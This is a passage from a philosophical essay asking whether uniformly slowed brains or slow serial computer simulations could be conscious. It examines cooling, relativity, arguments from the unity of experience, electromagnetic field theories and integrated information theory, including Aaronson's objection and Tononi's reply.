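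Campero and colleagues classify the claim that physical time matters as level 2, degree 1. They cite Ritchie and Klein's work on real-time computing, in which correct timing is part of the task. For instance, a controller that inflates an airbag a second after the crash fails at its task, even though its output is right. They think that adding timing to the definition of a computation violates the letter of some versions of computational functionalism but respects the spirit.

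The classification covers digital machines in general, so an objection classed as mild can still rule out consciousness in a slow run. If consciousness needs a minimum speed, a digital simulation might meet it at k = 1 but not at k = 1,000. Real-time computing doesn't support a minimum speed in clock time, because an airbag's deadline depends on how fast the passenger is moving.

The framework puts Seth's view and earlier work by Aru, who co-wrote the framework, under biological complexity, at level 3 and degree 2. Milinkovic and Aru's later theory doesn't fit in one place. If continuous change is essential, it resembles the claim that consciousness needs analog processing, which the framework puts at level 2 and degree 3. Its claim that software and hardware are inseparable fits better at level 3. Resonance theory is closest to theories that locate consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic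 field, at level 3 and degree 3.

| View | Uniformly slowed brain | Slow digital simulation | What the view rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed in clock time | No experience below the minimum | No experience below the minimum | Slow hardware |
| Seth | Same experience, if decay slows too | Probably none at any speed | Computational functionalism |
| Milinkovic and Aru | Same experience | None at any speed, if their conditions are necessary | Digital hardware, but not computation in a wider sense |
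| Hunt and Schooler | Same experience | Not the simulated person's, at any speed | Computational functionalism |

Only the first view makes slowness itself the problem. The other three count against a simulation because of what it is made of or how it works. They count just as much against one that runs at normal speed, so they aren't evidence that a mind can't run slowly.

### Cooling a brain

Chemical reactions slow down in the cold, so a cold brain might seem a natural test of slow minds. Normal body temperature is about 37°C. People with accidental hypothermia typically become confused or drowsy below 32°C and lose consciousness at around 28°C. Surgeons sometimes cool patients to about 18°C so they can stop the circulation during an operation. At such temperatures the brain can show no detectable electrical activity, yet patients can recover after rewarming.

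Biologists describe the effect of temperature on a process by its Q10, the factor by which its rate rises when the temperature goes up by 10°C. Cooling by ΔT degrees slows the process by a factor of

k = Q10^(ΔT/10).

If every process in the brain had a Q10 of 2.5, cooling from 37°C to 28°C would give a k of about 2.3. Someone might conclude that experience stops when a brain runs at less than half its normal speed. If that were true, almost no slow simulation of a human brain would have experience.

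But Q10 varies between processes. It is about 1.3 for diffusion and around 3 for the opening and closing of many of the channels that let charged particles into neurons. Over the same 9°C, diffusion slows by a factor of about 1.3 and the channels by about 2.7, so their relative speed changes by a factor of about two. Some signals may then arrive too late relative to others, or fail altogether. Cold also reduces blood flow and alters the voltages across cell membranes. A person who loses consciousness at 28°C may do so because the relative timing of signals has been disrupted or because some activity has stopped, neither of which would happen in a uniformly slowed brain.

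Some nervous systems cope with cold much better. In 2010, Lamont Tang, Eve Marder and colleagues reported on the circuit of neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach. Its rhythm was about four times faster at 23°C than at 7°C, but each neuron kept firing at nearly the same point in the cycle. Cooling therefore slowed the circuit almost uniformly, and it kept working. Crabs live in water whose temperature varies, whereas human brains have evolved to work at a nearly constant temperature. The crab circuit makes it less surprising that human brains fail in the cold for reasons other than slowness, but it isn't evidence that a slow brain would be conscious.

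Milder changes in temperature also affect people's estimates of time. In the 1930s, the physiologist Hudson Hoagland asked his wife, who had a fever, to count to 60 at what felt like one number per second, and found that she counted faster when her temperature was higher. Alan Baddeley reported in 1966 that divers counted more slowly after cold seawater had lowered their body temperature. With a Q10 of 2.5, a drop of 1°C should slow the count by about 10 per cent. Counting measures how fast people mark out seconds, which may differ from how long the seconds feel. The divers were still conscious, but a slowdown of 10 per cent is far too small to reveal a limit at k = 10 or k = 1,000.

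### Travelling close to the speed of light

Relativity seems to provide a cleaner case, because it slows everything equally. If a spaceship passes the Earth at a constant speed v, and c is the speed of light, one second on the ship's clocks takes

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

seconds as measured from the Earth. At 99.99995 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1,000. Measured from the Earth, each second of a passenger's brain activity takes almost 17 minutes. According to relativity, though, everything on board happens as it would on a ship at rest, so we would expect her to have ordinary experiences.

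The passenger's case does not show that a brain slowed by a factor of 1,000 must be conscious. The slowdown factor k compares a mind with a clock beside it, and the passenger's k is 1 because nothing has slowed down in her own frame of reference. Someone who believes in a minimum speed can therefore accept that she is conscious and still deny that a slowed brain on Earth would be.

If consciousness requires a minimum processing speed, that speed must be measured by a clock that moves with the brain. A brain can't be required to be fast enough by every observer's clock. In 1991, a detector in Utah recorded a cosmic ray with so much energy that, if it was a proton, its Lorentz factor (γ) was over 300 billion. By a clock travelling with it, a second of activity in your brain would take about 10,000 years, yet you don't lose consciousness when such a particle passes.

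With that correction, the passenger and the slowed brain are physically different. An atomic clock beside the slowed brain would tick 1,000 times for each second of simulated time, while one beside the passenger would tick once. If someone also slowed the atomic clock and every other process nearby, no instrument in the room could detect the change, and the slowed person's situation would be like the passenger's.

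## Whether a unified experience needs many things happening at once

A fast serial computer can simulate a brain at its normal pace, so a minimum speed wouldn't rule it out. Some people think that it still couldn't be conscious, because it never does more than one thing at a time. Someone watching fireworks from a garden sees a red flash, hears a bang and feels cold air on her face, all in one experience. The argument from this unity goes as follows:

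1. *Unity*: an experience presents many features together.
2. *Overlap*: if an experience presents features together, their vehicles (the physical processes that carry them) must occur together.
3. *One at a time*: in a serial machine, only one process occurs at a time.
4. Therefore, a serial machine has no unified experience.

If the argument works, it rules out unified experience in serial simulations at any speed, but not in a uniformly slowed brain, whose parts all still work at once.

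### The binding problem

The argument builds on what neuroscientists call the binding problem. Different brain regions process the colour, shape and movement of what someone sees. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) asks how these separate results combine into one percept.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, distinguish feature binding from phenomenal binding. Feature binding matches features to objects. If you see a red square beside a blue triangle, your brain has to register that the red goes with the square. Phenomenal binding combines everything you are aware of, such as a blue chair, the smell of the garden around it and an unrelated twinge of back pain, into a single experience.

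Feature binding is easy for a serial computer, which can store "red" and "square" in one record and "blue" and "triangle" in another. The unity argument is about phenomenal binding, and William James explained in 1890 why that is harder. If twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, however intently, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. All twelve thoughts can occur at the same moment, so James's example also shows that simultaneity isn't enough to unify an experience, though *Overlap* claims only that it is necessary.

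### Dated letters

*Overlap* is appealing partly because people confuse vehicle with content. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate the difference with the British Empire before the telegraph. In their example, diplomats sign a peace treaty in Belgium on day 1, and armies that haven't heard about it fight a battle at New Orleans on day 15. News of the battle reaches the British commander in Calcutta on day 35, and news of the treaty on day 40. The letters (the vehicles) arrive in the reverse order of the events they report (the content), but he can still tell which event came first because the letters are dated.

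A serial simulation assigns each signal a moment of simulated time. Dennett and Kinsbourne doubt that neurons timestamp their signals, but they think the brain can work out the order of events by comparing what different signals contain. Similarly, a film editor who has lost the timing marks can slide a soundtrack until it fits the pictures.

In an illusion called colour phi, an experimenter briefly flashes a spot of one colour and then, a short distance away, a spot of another. People see a single spot move across and abruptly change colour halfway. The brain can't have produced the new colour before it registered the second flash, so the order in which people experience events needn't match the order in which the brain processed them.

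Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that timing sometimes matters for reasons beyond a creature's need to act in time. For example, the visual system distinguishes leftward from rightward movement by which of two signals comes first, but slowing every process by the same factor preserves that order.

The letters don't quite refute *Overlap*, however. They show that a brain can represent two events as simultaneous even if it represents them at different times. But features can belong to one experience without seeming simultaneous. When a clock goes tick-tock, you hear the tock as coming after the tick, yet you hear them as a pair. In the story, the news comes together because one commander reads both letters. A defender of *Overlap* can ask what plays the commander's part in a serial machine.

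Dennett and Kinsbourne deny that even a brain has a place where everything comes together. They call such a place the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought the pineal gland was the gateway to the mind. On their Multiple Drafts model, many processes across the brain keep revising different contents in parallel, and no single version is the true stream of consciousness. If they are right, there is no exact fact about which features someone experienced together at a given millisecond. *Unity* would then be only roughly true, and it would give no reason to require the vehicles to be exactly simultaneous.

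### Does experience share the timing of what it presents?

Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, argues instead that if you experience one event as coming before another, your experience of the first comes before your experience of the second. Critics reply that an experience of something green isn't itself green, so an experience of succession needn't have successive parts.

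Phillips replies that time is a special case. Experiences have no colour, but they do occur in time, and we seem to be aware of when they occur. If a traffic light changes from amber to red, you can say which colour you experienced first, but it makes no sense to ask which experience was redder. He adds that letters are a poor comparison, because a letter has no temporal structure of its own. A film does, and the order of the images within a scene arguably matches the order of the events they show.

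If Phillips is right, the flash and the bang seem simultaneous only if the experiences of them are simultaneous. But his claim is about experiences and, as Arstila notes in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, is neutral about neural processing. Deriving *Overlap* from it requires a further principle. In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello take one such principle from the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, which is that an experience occupies exactly the same stretch of time as its corresponding physical process.

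Even this principle poses little problem for a serial machine. Phillips thinks that the basic units of experience last about half a second, and that what is true at an instant depends on the longer stretch around it. If a simulation advances in steps of a quarter of a millisecond, half a simulated second takes 2,000 rounds. In each round, the processor updates the cells that represent the flash and the cells that represent the bang. The two series of updates start and finish within one round of each other, so they cover almost exactly the same period, whatever the value of k. The processor alternates between them on a much finer scale than any experience that Phillips recognizes.

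If every experience must last for some minimum time, then whether someone is conscious now, including a mind run on a slow machine, can depend entirely on what happens next. This is a strange consequence. Builes and Impagnatiello describe a person looking at a red wall at noon, and a perfect duplicate in an identical room that blows up immediately afterwards. They think the duplicate is clearly conscious at noon too, since nothing up to then distinguishes the two, but a minimum length could rule this out because the explosion cuts the duplicate's experience short.

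This would take half a second in a human brain, and 50 years on a machine that spends a century simulating each second. If an operator switched the machine on today and off next year, it would turn out that nobody had been conscious today. Builes and Impagnatiello reject the idea that basic experiences have a minimum length. If they are right, we can't dismiss the processor's working one step at a time as too fine a detail to matter, and we have to ask what a serial machine contains at a single instant.

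### What a serial machine contains at an instant

A serial machine changes one thing at a time, but its memory holds everything else in the meantime. In the method described earlier, the processor leaves one complete list of the simulated neurons' states untouched while it fills in the next, so throughout the run the memory holds at least one complete state of the simulated brain, including both the flash and the bang. Ordinary processors also aren't strictly serial, since a typical one works on 64 bits at once.

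Someone could reply that merely holding information isn't enough, since a library holds all its books at once and nobody thinks the books share an experience. But a brain at a single instant is much like the library. The neurons that respond to the flash and those that respond to the bang each have their own voltages, but no signal can pass between them in an instant. They are connected only by their later effects, and so are the cells of a computer's memory.

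The remaining difference is that a huge number of neurons are active in the brain at any instant, whereas only a few cells change in the serial machine while the rest keep their states. If experience depends only on the parts that are active at the time, as Maudlin assumes in his argument about Olympia, almost nothing in the serial machine can contribute to it. But much of the machine can contribute if experience can also depend on states that persist. The unity argument therefore needs something like Maudlin's assumption and gives no independent reason to believe it.

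### How wide is "at once"?

Even brains can't meet a very strict version of *Overlap* if the vehicles have to interact. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross from one hemisphere to the other, so the left half can affect the right half only after a delay. Dennett and Kinsbourne say that slow signals spread the brain's point of view over up to several hundred milliseconds. In many tasks, people can't tell which of two events came first if the events are less than about 50 milliseconds apart.

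Exact simultaneity would be a poor requirement anyway, because relativity makes it depend on the observer. Suppose that two events in your brain are a distance L apart and simultaneous for you. For someone who walks past at speed v, they are separated by up to about

Δt = vL/c²,

where c is the speed of light. For events 10 centimetres apart and a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, this is less than two billionths of a billionth of a second. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that if binding required exact synchrony, even this would disrupt it. A tolerance of a few milliseconds avoids the problem, but then someone has to say how large the tolerance is and what sets it.

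Suppose "at once" means that the parts carrying an experience must be able to affect one another within a window of length T. If a signal normally takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain, the condition is

k × 10 ms ≤ T.

If T is fixed at 50 milliseconds of clock time, k can't be more than 5. This limit applies to both a slowed brain and a serial simulation, because a signal takes k × 10 milliseconds of clock time to cross either one. If the window also stretches by a factor of k, T becomes k × 50 milliseconds and k cancels out.

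| Machine | Time for a signal to cross | Fixed window of 50 ms | Window that stretches with k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brain | 10 ms | Passes | Passes |
| Fast serial simulation, k = 1 | 10 ms | Passes | Passes |
| Uniformly slowed brain, k = 1,000 | 10 s | Fails | Passes |
| Slow serial simulation, k = 1,000 | 10 s | Fails | Passes |

Neither kind of time window separates parallel machines from serial ones. If the window is fixed, a serial machine can meet the requirement by running fast enough, so the unity argument only sets a minimum speed. If the window stretches as processing slows, every machine meets the requirement. The stretching window is more plausible, because the brain's own processes seem to set its width. For instance, a neuron adds up inputs that arrive within roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds of each other, before the charge leaks away through its membrane. In a uniformly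 slowed brain, the charge would leak more slowly too, so the neuron would add up inputs that arrive further apart.

A view that counts the slowed brain as conscious but not the fast serial machine would have to require that the physical states carrying an experience be present together at each instant, however long they take to affect one another. Brains do respond to events that happen almost together, such as two signals reaching a neuron, but a serial simulation reproduces those responses. Any further contribution from overlap would not change what the brain does, so it is hard to see what evidence there could be for it.

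### Binding by synchronized firing

In 1981, Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that neurons solve the feature-binding problem by firing at nearly the same time when they represent features of the same object. When you look at a red square and a blue triangle, your "red" and "square" neurons would fire together, and your "blue" and "triangle" neurons would fire together at slightly different moments. In 1989, Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues reported evidence for this from pairs of neurons in the visual cortex of cats, each responding to a different part of the scene. The pairs synchronized most when one long bar moved across both parts, less when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and not at all when the bars moved in opposite directions. A year later, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that rhythms of around 40 cycles per second might underlie visual awareness.

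Other experiments didn't find the expected pattern. In 2003, Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner reported on monkeys watching overlapping stripes that can look like either one moving surface or two. The neurons they recorded were no more synchronized when the stripes looked like one surface. Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon had already objected that synchrony could at most label features the brain had matched, without explaining how it matched them. By 2003, Crick and Koch no longer thought synchronized firing was sufficient for consciousness. Many neuroscientists now study synchrony because it may help signals pass from one brain region to another.

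Some field theorists still hold that a unified experience requires events that overlap in time. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* describes synchronous firing as the most reliable neural correlate of consciousness. McFadden cites an experiment with monkeys that had learned to respond when a red dot disappeared. The firing of neurons in two early visual areas didn't track what the monkeys perceived, but electrical rhythms of 9 to 30 cycles per second in the same areas did. This is only indirect evidence, because researchers presume that synchronized neurons produced the rhythms but haven't measured it.

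Vast numbers of neurons fire together during an epileptic seizure, yet the patient is often unconscious, so synchrony isn't enough for consciousness. McFadden replies that such uniform activity carries no information about the world. If that is true, something besides synchrony has to explain consciousness.

Synchrony also seems unsuited to unifying a whole experience. You see the square and the triangle together, although on von der Malsburg's proposal the neurons for the square fire at different moments from those for the triangle. If only synchronous firing could put features into the same experience, you would have separate experiences of the square and the triangle.

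A uniformly slowed brain keeps whatever synchrony contributes, because the period over which receiving neurons add up their inputs stretches with the gaps between spikes. A slow machine with a separate processor for each neuron can also have synchrony, but a serial computer has it only in simulated time.

### McFadden's electromagnetic field

McFadden thinks synchrony matters because of the electromagnetic field it produces. He argues that consciousness is information in this field, basing his argument on a contrast between integrating information in time and integrating it in space.

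An AND gate, a basic component of computers, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Its output at one moment depends on both inputs at an earlier moment, but a single output bit can't contain two input bits, and by then the inputs may have changed. McFadden concludes that the integrated information never exists in any physical state. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* applies the point to a computer that forecasts rain, because the steps behind the forecast all happen at different times. McFadden thinks signals between neurons also integrate information only in this way.

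A field, on the other hand, combines the influences of many charges at every point in space. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the electric fields that individual neurons produce, the total field at a point x is

E(x) = E₁(x) + E₂(x) + ...

According to McFadden, a field can hold a whole experience in one physical state. The neurons have to fire in synchrony so that their contributions are available at the same time.

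This contrast is weaker than it looks. An AND gate may lose its inputs, but a computer can keep them in memory for as long as needed. A sum doesn't contain its terms either. Knowing that two numbers add up to 10 doesn't tell you whether they are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. Likewise, the electric field at one point and one instant is just a strength and a direction, which countless arrangements of neurons could produce.

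McFadden compares the field to a television signal that a thousand phones can pick up in a thousand places. But each phone receives the programme as a voltage that changes over time, so the example relies on integration in time. If the information instead belongs to the field as a whole, it is spread out in space, much like the information in neurons or memory cells. *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness* claims that "wired" systems only look integrated to an external observer, but one neuron can affect another whether or not anyone observes it.

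Split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, raise another problem. They appear to have two separate streams of consciousness, although each patient's brain still has one electromagnetic field. McFadden answers that fields weaken rapidly with distance. By his estimate, the field of a single firing neuron extends over only about 80 micrometres and reaches at most about 200 other neurons. Unity across the brain therefore requires relays of synchronized neurons, which the surgery cuts. This would explain the two streams, but it means that connections between neurons, with their delays, unify the parts of an experience that arise in distant brain regions.

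Experiments show that weak fields can influence when neurons fire. But *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* notes that neurons and the field depend on each other so closely that their effects are hard to separate, and that most field theories don't yet specify which fields are conscious. *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion* objects that these theories also can't easily explain the felt qualities of experience without panpsychism, the view that experience exists throughout nature.

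McFadden holds that no computer that works solely through matter will ever be conscious, whatever its speed or architecture. On this view, a slow machine of this kind with a billion processors would be no more conscious than a slow serial one. But a uniformly slowed brain should keep its experience. If its ions moved a thousand times more slowly, its electric currents would be a thousand times weaker, but the tissue would also conduct a thousand times less well, so the voltages would stay the same. The electric field would go through the same patterns more slowly.

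A slow computer might also qualify if it used fields to compute. McFadden describes a chip that researchers at the University of Sussex bred by artificial selection to tell two musical tones apart. Some of its components weren't wired to the inputs or outputs, yet the chip worked less well without them. He thinks they affected the rest of the chip through electromagnetic fields.

### Fields with boundaries

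If a field unites everything in it, we need to know why an experience stops where it does, because electromagnetic fields have no edges and only get weaker with distance. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this the boundary problem and credit the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed account of it, in 1998. Rosenberg asked why consciousness exists at the level of a person and not at the level of a cell or a society. The problem arises for computational theories too, because causal connections extend beyond the skull, through the fingers to a keyboard and from there to other people.

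Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that each moment of experience is a pocket of the electromagnetic field that closes in on itself, somewhat like a section of a twisted balloon. A pocket might be several centimetres across and last a few milliseconds, during which energy in the relevant range of frequencies can't cross its surface. Its boundary is topological, meaning that it depends on properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Observers in relative motion agree about topology even when they disagree about simultaneity, and in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, Gómez-Emilsson treats this as a main reason to prefer a topological boundary. He argues that since our experiences are real for everyone, nothing that varies between observers could bind them.

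Gómez-Emilsson (2022), in *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem*, concludes that digital computers will remain unconscious until they compute with fields that have such boundaries. The philosopher David Pearce reaches a similar conclusion from quantum physics. He argues that classical neurons or processors could be only "mind dust", separate specks of experience, and that quantum coherence unites the neurons of a waking brain. If Tegmark's calculation is right, coherence in the brain disappears so quickly that Pearce's unified states would last far less time than any nerve impulse.

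Experiences may not have sharp boundaries. Your visual field has no visible edge, and things towards the side become harder to make out. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that the boundary separates what is experienced at all, however faintly, from what isn't. They need experiences to have sharp boundaries only some of the time, but introspection may not be accurate enough to show even that.

The physics is also uncertain. Magnetic field lines almost always form closed loops, in electrical appliances as well as brains, so closed loops alone can't mark out a human experience. The pockets also have to trap energy. Physicists have produced knotted beams of light, but the brain's fields change far more slowly than those of light. In empty space, a wave with a frequency of 40 cycles per second is about 7,500 kilometres long, and it is hard to see how a few centimetres of tissue could enclose it.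 Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose to test the idea by modelling the brain's fields, looking for closed pockets and then disrupting them with electromagnetic pulses. If they are right, the pulses should briefly stop the subject's experience rather than just change it.

If the brain's fields and neurons slowed down by the same factor, each pocket would last longer, a few seconds instead of a few milliseconds at k = 1,000. Its topology would not change, so the slowed brain would keep its experience. A machine with a separate digital processor for each neuron would lack the right kind of pocket at any speed.

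A pocket that lasts a few milliseconds is too short to contain even one note of a song. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think successive pockets seem to form a continuous experience because each one takes in information from the brain's short-term memory. In their theory, the notes of a melody can seem to belong together even though they are experienced in pockets that never exist at the same time. A serial computer can also pass information from each step to the next through its memory. They would answer that each pocket, unlike a step of a digital computation, contains a brief experience.

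## Whether the hardware must share the mind's causal structure

Integrated information theory (IIT), proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers a different reason for denying that a serial computer has a unified experience. Tononi requires the physical parts of a system to affect one another so thoroughly that dividing the system in any way would destroy some of its causal power. He does not require simultaneous activity or an electromagnetic field, but he thinks no program can make up for hardware that lacks this causal structure. A slow machine could therefore be conscious while a much faster one running the same simulation is not.

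### What integrated information measures

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch start from features they think every experience has, including unity. If you see the word HONEYMOON on a blank page, you have a single experience of the whole word, not one experience of HONEY and another of MOON. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have such an experience. Their answer relies on *cause-effect power*, the extent to which a system's present state constrains its own past and future states. For example, if an exclusive-or gate is on, its two inputs must have differed a moment ago, and the gate's state makes some later states of the system more likely than others.

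Cause-effect power depends on what the parts could do as well as on what they are doing, so under IIT a brain with silent neurons can be conscious. According to Tononi and Koch, a neuron disabled by a drug contributes nothing, even though it is just as silent. So they do not rule out consciousness in a serial computer merely because most of its memory cells are idle at any moment.

Integrated information, written Φ ("phi"), measures how much of this power belongs to the system as a whole. To find it, one cuts the influence of some parts on the rest, calculates how much the system's cause-effect power changes, and repeats this for every possible cut. Φ is the change that the least damaging cut makes. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the parts don't form a single system. A chain that only passes signals forward has a Φ of zero, because cutting the influence of later parts on earlier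 ones changes nothing. Tononi and Koch use the measure to explain why people can lose most of the cerebellum and remain conscious, although it contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so cutting the links between them changes little.

Many overlapping groups of neurons have some integrated information (Φ). Tononi and Koch hold that only the group with the most has an experience, since otherwise the same neurons would belong to several minds at once. A tiny physical change can therefore have a large effect. Suppose that a whole brain has a Φ of 10.1 and each hemisphere alone has a Φ of 10 (made-up figures). If the fibres between the hemispheres weaken slightly and the whole brain's Φ drops to 9.9, one mind becomes two. Tononi and Koch predict this sudden split, whereas Chalmers's argument about replacing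 neurons relies on the premise that such abrupt changes in experience are implausible.

### Why the length of a step doesn't matter

The same rule determines a system's grain, meaning the size of its units and the time between one state and the next. One can describe a brain as neurons that change over tenths of a second or as molecules that change over far shorter times. According to IIT, the system exists at the grain where Φ is greatest, and the other grains add no experiences.

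In the pair of units that swap values, for example, each unit's value after one step depends entirely on the other's old value, so cutting either connection makes a difference. Over two steps, each unit gets its own value back, so neither appears to affect the other, a cut makes no difference, and Φ is zero. If the units hold their values until each step ends, Φ is also zero over a hundredth of a step, because neither unit has affected the other yet. The pair therefore forms a single system at the grain of one step, however long that step takes.

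The point holds for any uniformly slowed system. Let T(s → s′; τ) be the probability that a system in state s will be in state s′ after a time τ. If every process runs k times more slowly, the new probabilities satisfy

Tₖ(s → s′; kτ) = T(s → s′; τ).

Since one calculates Φ from these probabilities, it follows that

Φₖ(kτ) = Φ(τ).

Slowing the system moves the peak in Φ to a longer interval without changing its value. If Φ in a brain peaks at an interval of 100 milliseconds, it peaks at 100 seconds when the system runs 1,000 times slower (k = 1,000).

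Tononi and Koch say that experience flows at a particular speed, with each experience covering perhaps a hundred milliseconds, and that nobody also has a slower experience covering an hour. This only rules out a *second* experience in the same brain at the same time, and doesn't set a minimum speed. If a brain were slowed by a factor of k = 36,000, its grain would be an hour, and nothing in the theory prevents that brain from having its usual experience.

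In practice, slowness could still lower a chip's integrated information (Φ). If a slow chip's memory decays at its normal rate, errors build up during each long step, and the chip's present state constrains its next state less. A chip that imitates neurons also contains transistors, and if these have more integrated information at their own finer grain, they will exclude the larger system from consciousness, but this could happen just as easily at normal speed.

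### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall, Tononi, Koch and colleagues, 2024) applies IIT to a computer simple enough to analyse completely. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarizes the main example, in which the computer simulates PQRS, a network of four logic gates. The researchers designed the computer from 117 logic gates, and it uses a program held in its memory to reproduce everything that PQRS does. They then calculated the integrated information of both systems.

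The four gates of PQRS form a single system with a Φ above zero and a rich structure of causes and effects. The computer as a whole has a Φ of zero. Some fragments of it, such as the memory registers and the clock, have a little integrated information, but their causal structure is trivial and would be the same whichever network the computer simulated. Findlay and colleagues also show that their conclusion doesn't depend on what the simulated system does, and they think it may extend to a computer that simulates every neuron in a brain.

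The three-tick machine that swaps x and y helps show why a serial computer has such a low Φ. It needs a counter to track which tick comes next. The counter affects the memory cells, but in this simple machine no cell affects the counter. Cutting the cells' influence on the counter therefore makes no difference, so the whole machine has a Φ of zero. Leaving the counter out doesn't raise Φ. On the second tick, for instance, y determines the new value of x, but x has no effect on y.

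A computational functionalist will point out that x and y do swap over a full round of three ticks, and will ask why IIT lets the swapping pair exist at the grain of its own step but not the serial machine at the grain of a round. The current version of IIT counts a group of parts as one larger unit only if the group is itself irreducible, and no part can belong to two units. In a computer that simulates many neurons, every influence of one neuron on another passes through the same processor, so it is hard to see how to divide the hardware into one unit per neuron. A description that mentions only the ends of the rounds still predicts the machine's behaviour perfectly, but IIT's defenders reply that predicting a system is different from finding what causes what in it. *Only what exists can cause* gives the example of two identical rows of dominoes that start falling together, where a domino's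 fall in one row predicts falls in both rows but causes them only in its own.

This also explains why the program doesn't count. A general-purpose computer stores its program in the same kind of memory as its data, so loading a new program changes the states of some cells but not the wiring. Tononi and Koch compare consciousness to mass. A computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself, and they think a computer that simulates a brain doesn't acquire the brain's causal powers either. The comparison clarifies IIT's claim, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks consciousness is a matter of computation and so is unlike mass.

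### Wiring and speed come apart

Tononi and Koch suspect that an ordinary computer breaks up into many tiny systems whose cause-effect power is greatest "at the fast temporal scale of the computer clock". They reason that each component in a digital circuit receives signals from, and sends signals to, only a few others, so its strongest effects are on its immediate neighbours, one tick later. If such a system has any experience, the temporal grain of that experience is about a billionth of a second in a computer whose clock ticks a billion times per second.

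The experience described in this remark would belong to a handful of transistors, not to a simulated person living very fast. Running the simulation faster or slower would only change the length of each tick.

| Machine | What forms a single system | Grain | Experience according to IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | A large network of neurons | About 100 milliseconds | The person's |
| Circuit wired like a brain, k = 1,000 | The corresponding network of artificial neurons | About 100 seconds | Nearly the same as the person's |
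| Conventional computer, k = 1 | Small fragments of circuitry | About a nanosecond | Next to none, and not the person's |
| The same computer with its clock slowed 1,000 times | The same fragments | About a microsecond | Next to none, and not the person's |

The second row assumes that the artificial neurons have the right causal relations at the right grain. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that such a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. A proponent of the theory told Communications of the ACM that neuromorphic computers, whose circuits physically imitate networks of neurons, could also have much more integrated information than conventional computers. Findlay's result doesn't cover neuromorphic computers.

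*Only what exists can cause* allows that a very fast conventional computer could simulate your neurons and predict your choices before you made them. According to integrated information theory (IIT), the computer would still have none of your experience, however fast it ran.

Murray Shanahan criticizes this verdict in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), using variations on the gradual replacement of neurons. Once conventional hardware has replaced most of a person's neurons, a defender of IIT has to say that her descriptions of her experiences are false. But IIT also implies that her earlier descriptions came from a physical process that would have produced the same words without the experience. Shanahan sees a tension in what this implies about self-knowledge. IIT's defenders can explain when she would lose her experience, since each replacement changes the wiring,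 but they have more difficulty explaining how she ever knew she had it.

### Aaronson's objection and the conscious grid

Findlay's result counts against simulated minds only if integrated information is what matters. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, argues that it isn't, because simple devices can have more of it than any human brain. His calculation, from 2014, uses an early definition of Φ. Divide a system into two groups of parts, A and B. Set the parts in A at random, hold those in B at their present values, and measure how many bits of uncertainty this produces in the next state of B. Call this EI(A→B), the effective information from A to B. Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

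Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

For the swapping pair, this gives 1 + 1 = 2 bits over one step and 0 bits over two. Φ for a larger system is the value for its weakest division, with an adjustment so that very uneven divisions aren't automatically selected as the weakest.

Aaronson then describes a system that multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix. In effect, it treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and works out the polynomial's value at n points, using remainders after division by a prime number p. Each output depends on every input, so no division isolates one half from the other. After he alters the matrix slightly to avoid a tie between divisions, he gets

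Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p,

which is half of all the information the system can hold. If n were about 10^14, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for the brain. Yet DVD players perform much the same calculation to correct errors, and nobody thinks that starting a film creates a mind.

Aaronson argues that networks with only three wires per gate can integrate information almost as well as fully connected ones if the builder chooses the connections carefully. He is replying to the possible objection that a real circuit can't connect everything to everything. Such networks usually pass signals in one direction, but feeding the outputs back in as new inputs adds the missing loop.

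Tononi's written reply, "Why Scott Should Stare at a Blank Wall and Reconsider", accepts the conclusion and goes further, saying that even a flat grid of simple gates, each connected only to its neighbours, would be conscious. Cutting a grid of n gates in half severs a number of wires roughly proportional to √n, so a large enough grid can have any amount of integrated information. Tononi finds this less absurd than Aaronson does. When you stare at a blank wall, little happens in your visual field, but you still experience an expanse in which every point has its place among the others. Tononi thinks that grid-like areas at the back of the cortex account for this experience of space, so a grid might have something like it.

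He also thinks that intuition should give way to a theory that has succeeded in clearer cases, such as explaining why the cerebellum contributes so little to consciousness. Aaronson answers that we can't detect consciousness directly, so almost the only way to test a theory is to check whether it agrees with common sense about clear cases. If a theory implies that a DVD player might be more conscious than a person, he sees no reason to trust what it implies about harder cases. That seems right for clear cases, but a grid of gates is not an entirely clear case, because our only evidence about it is the intuition.

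Aaronson attacks only the claim that a lot of integrated information is *enough* for consciousness, and allows that it might be one of several necessary conditions. If it is, conventional computers don't meet it, and the example of conscious grids doesn't change that. His objection still weakens the case against simulations, because the main reason to think the condition is necessary is the success of a theory that also treats it as sufficient.

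IIT also allows for slow minds, so it can't support someone who rejects them because they seem absurd. The grid's integrated information doesn't depend on how often its gates change, which means that, according to the theory, a vast grid that updated once a century would be more conscious than a person.

### Functionalists who look inside the machine

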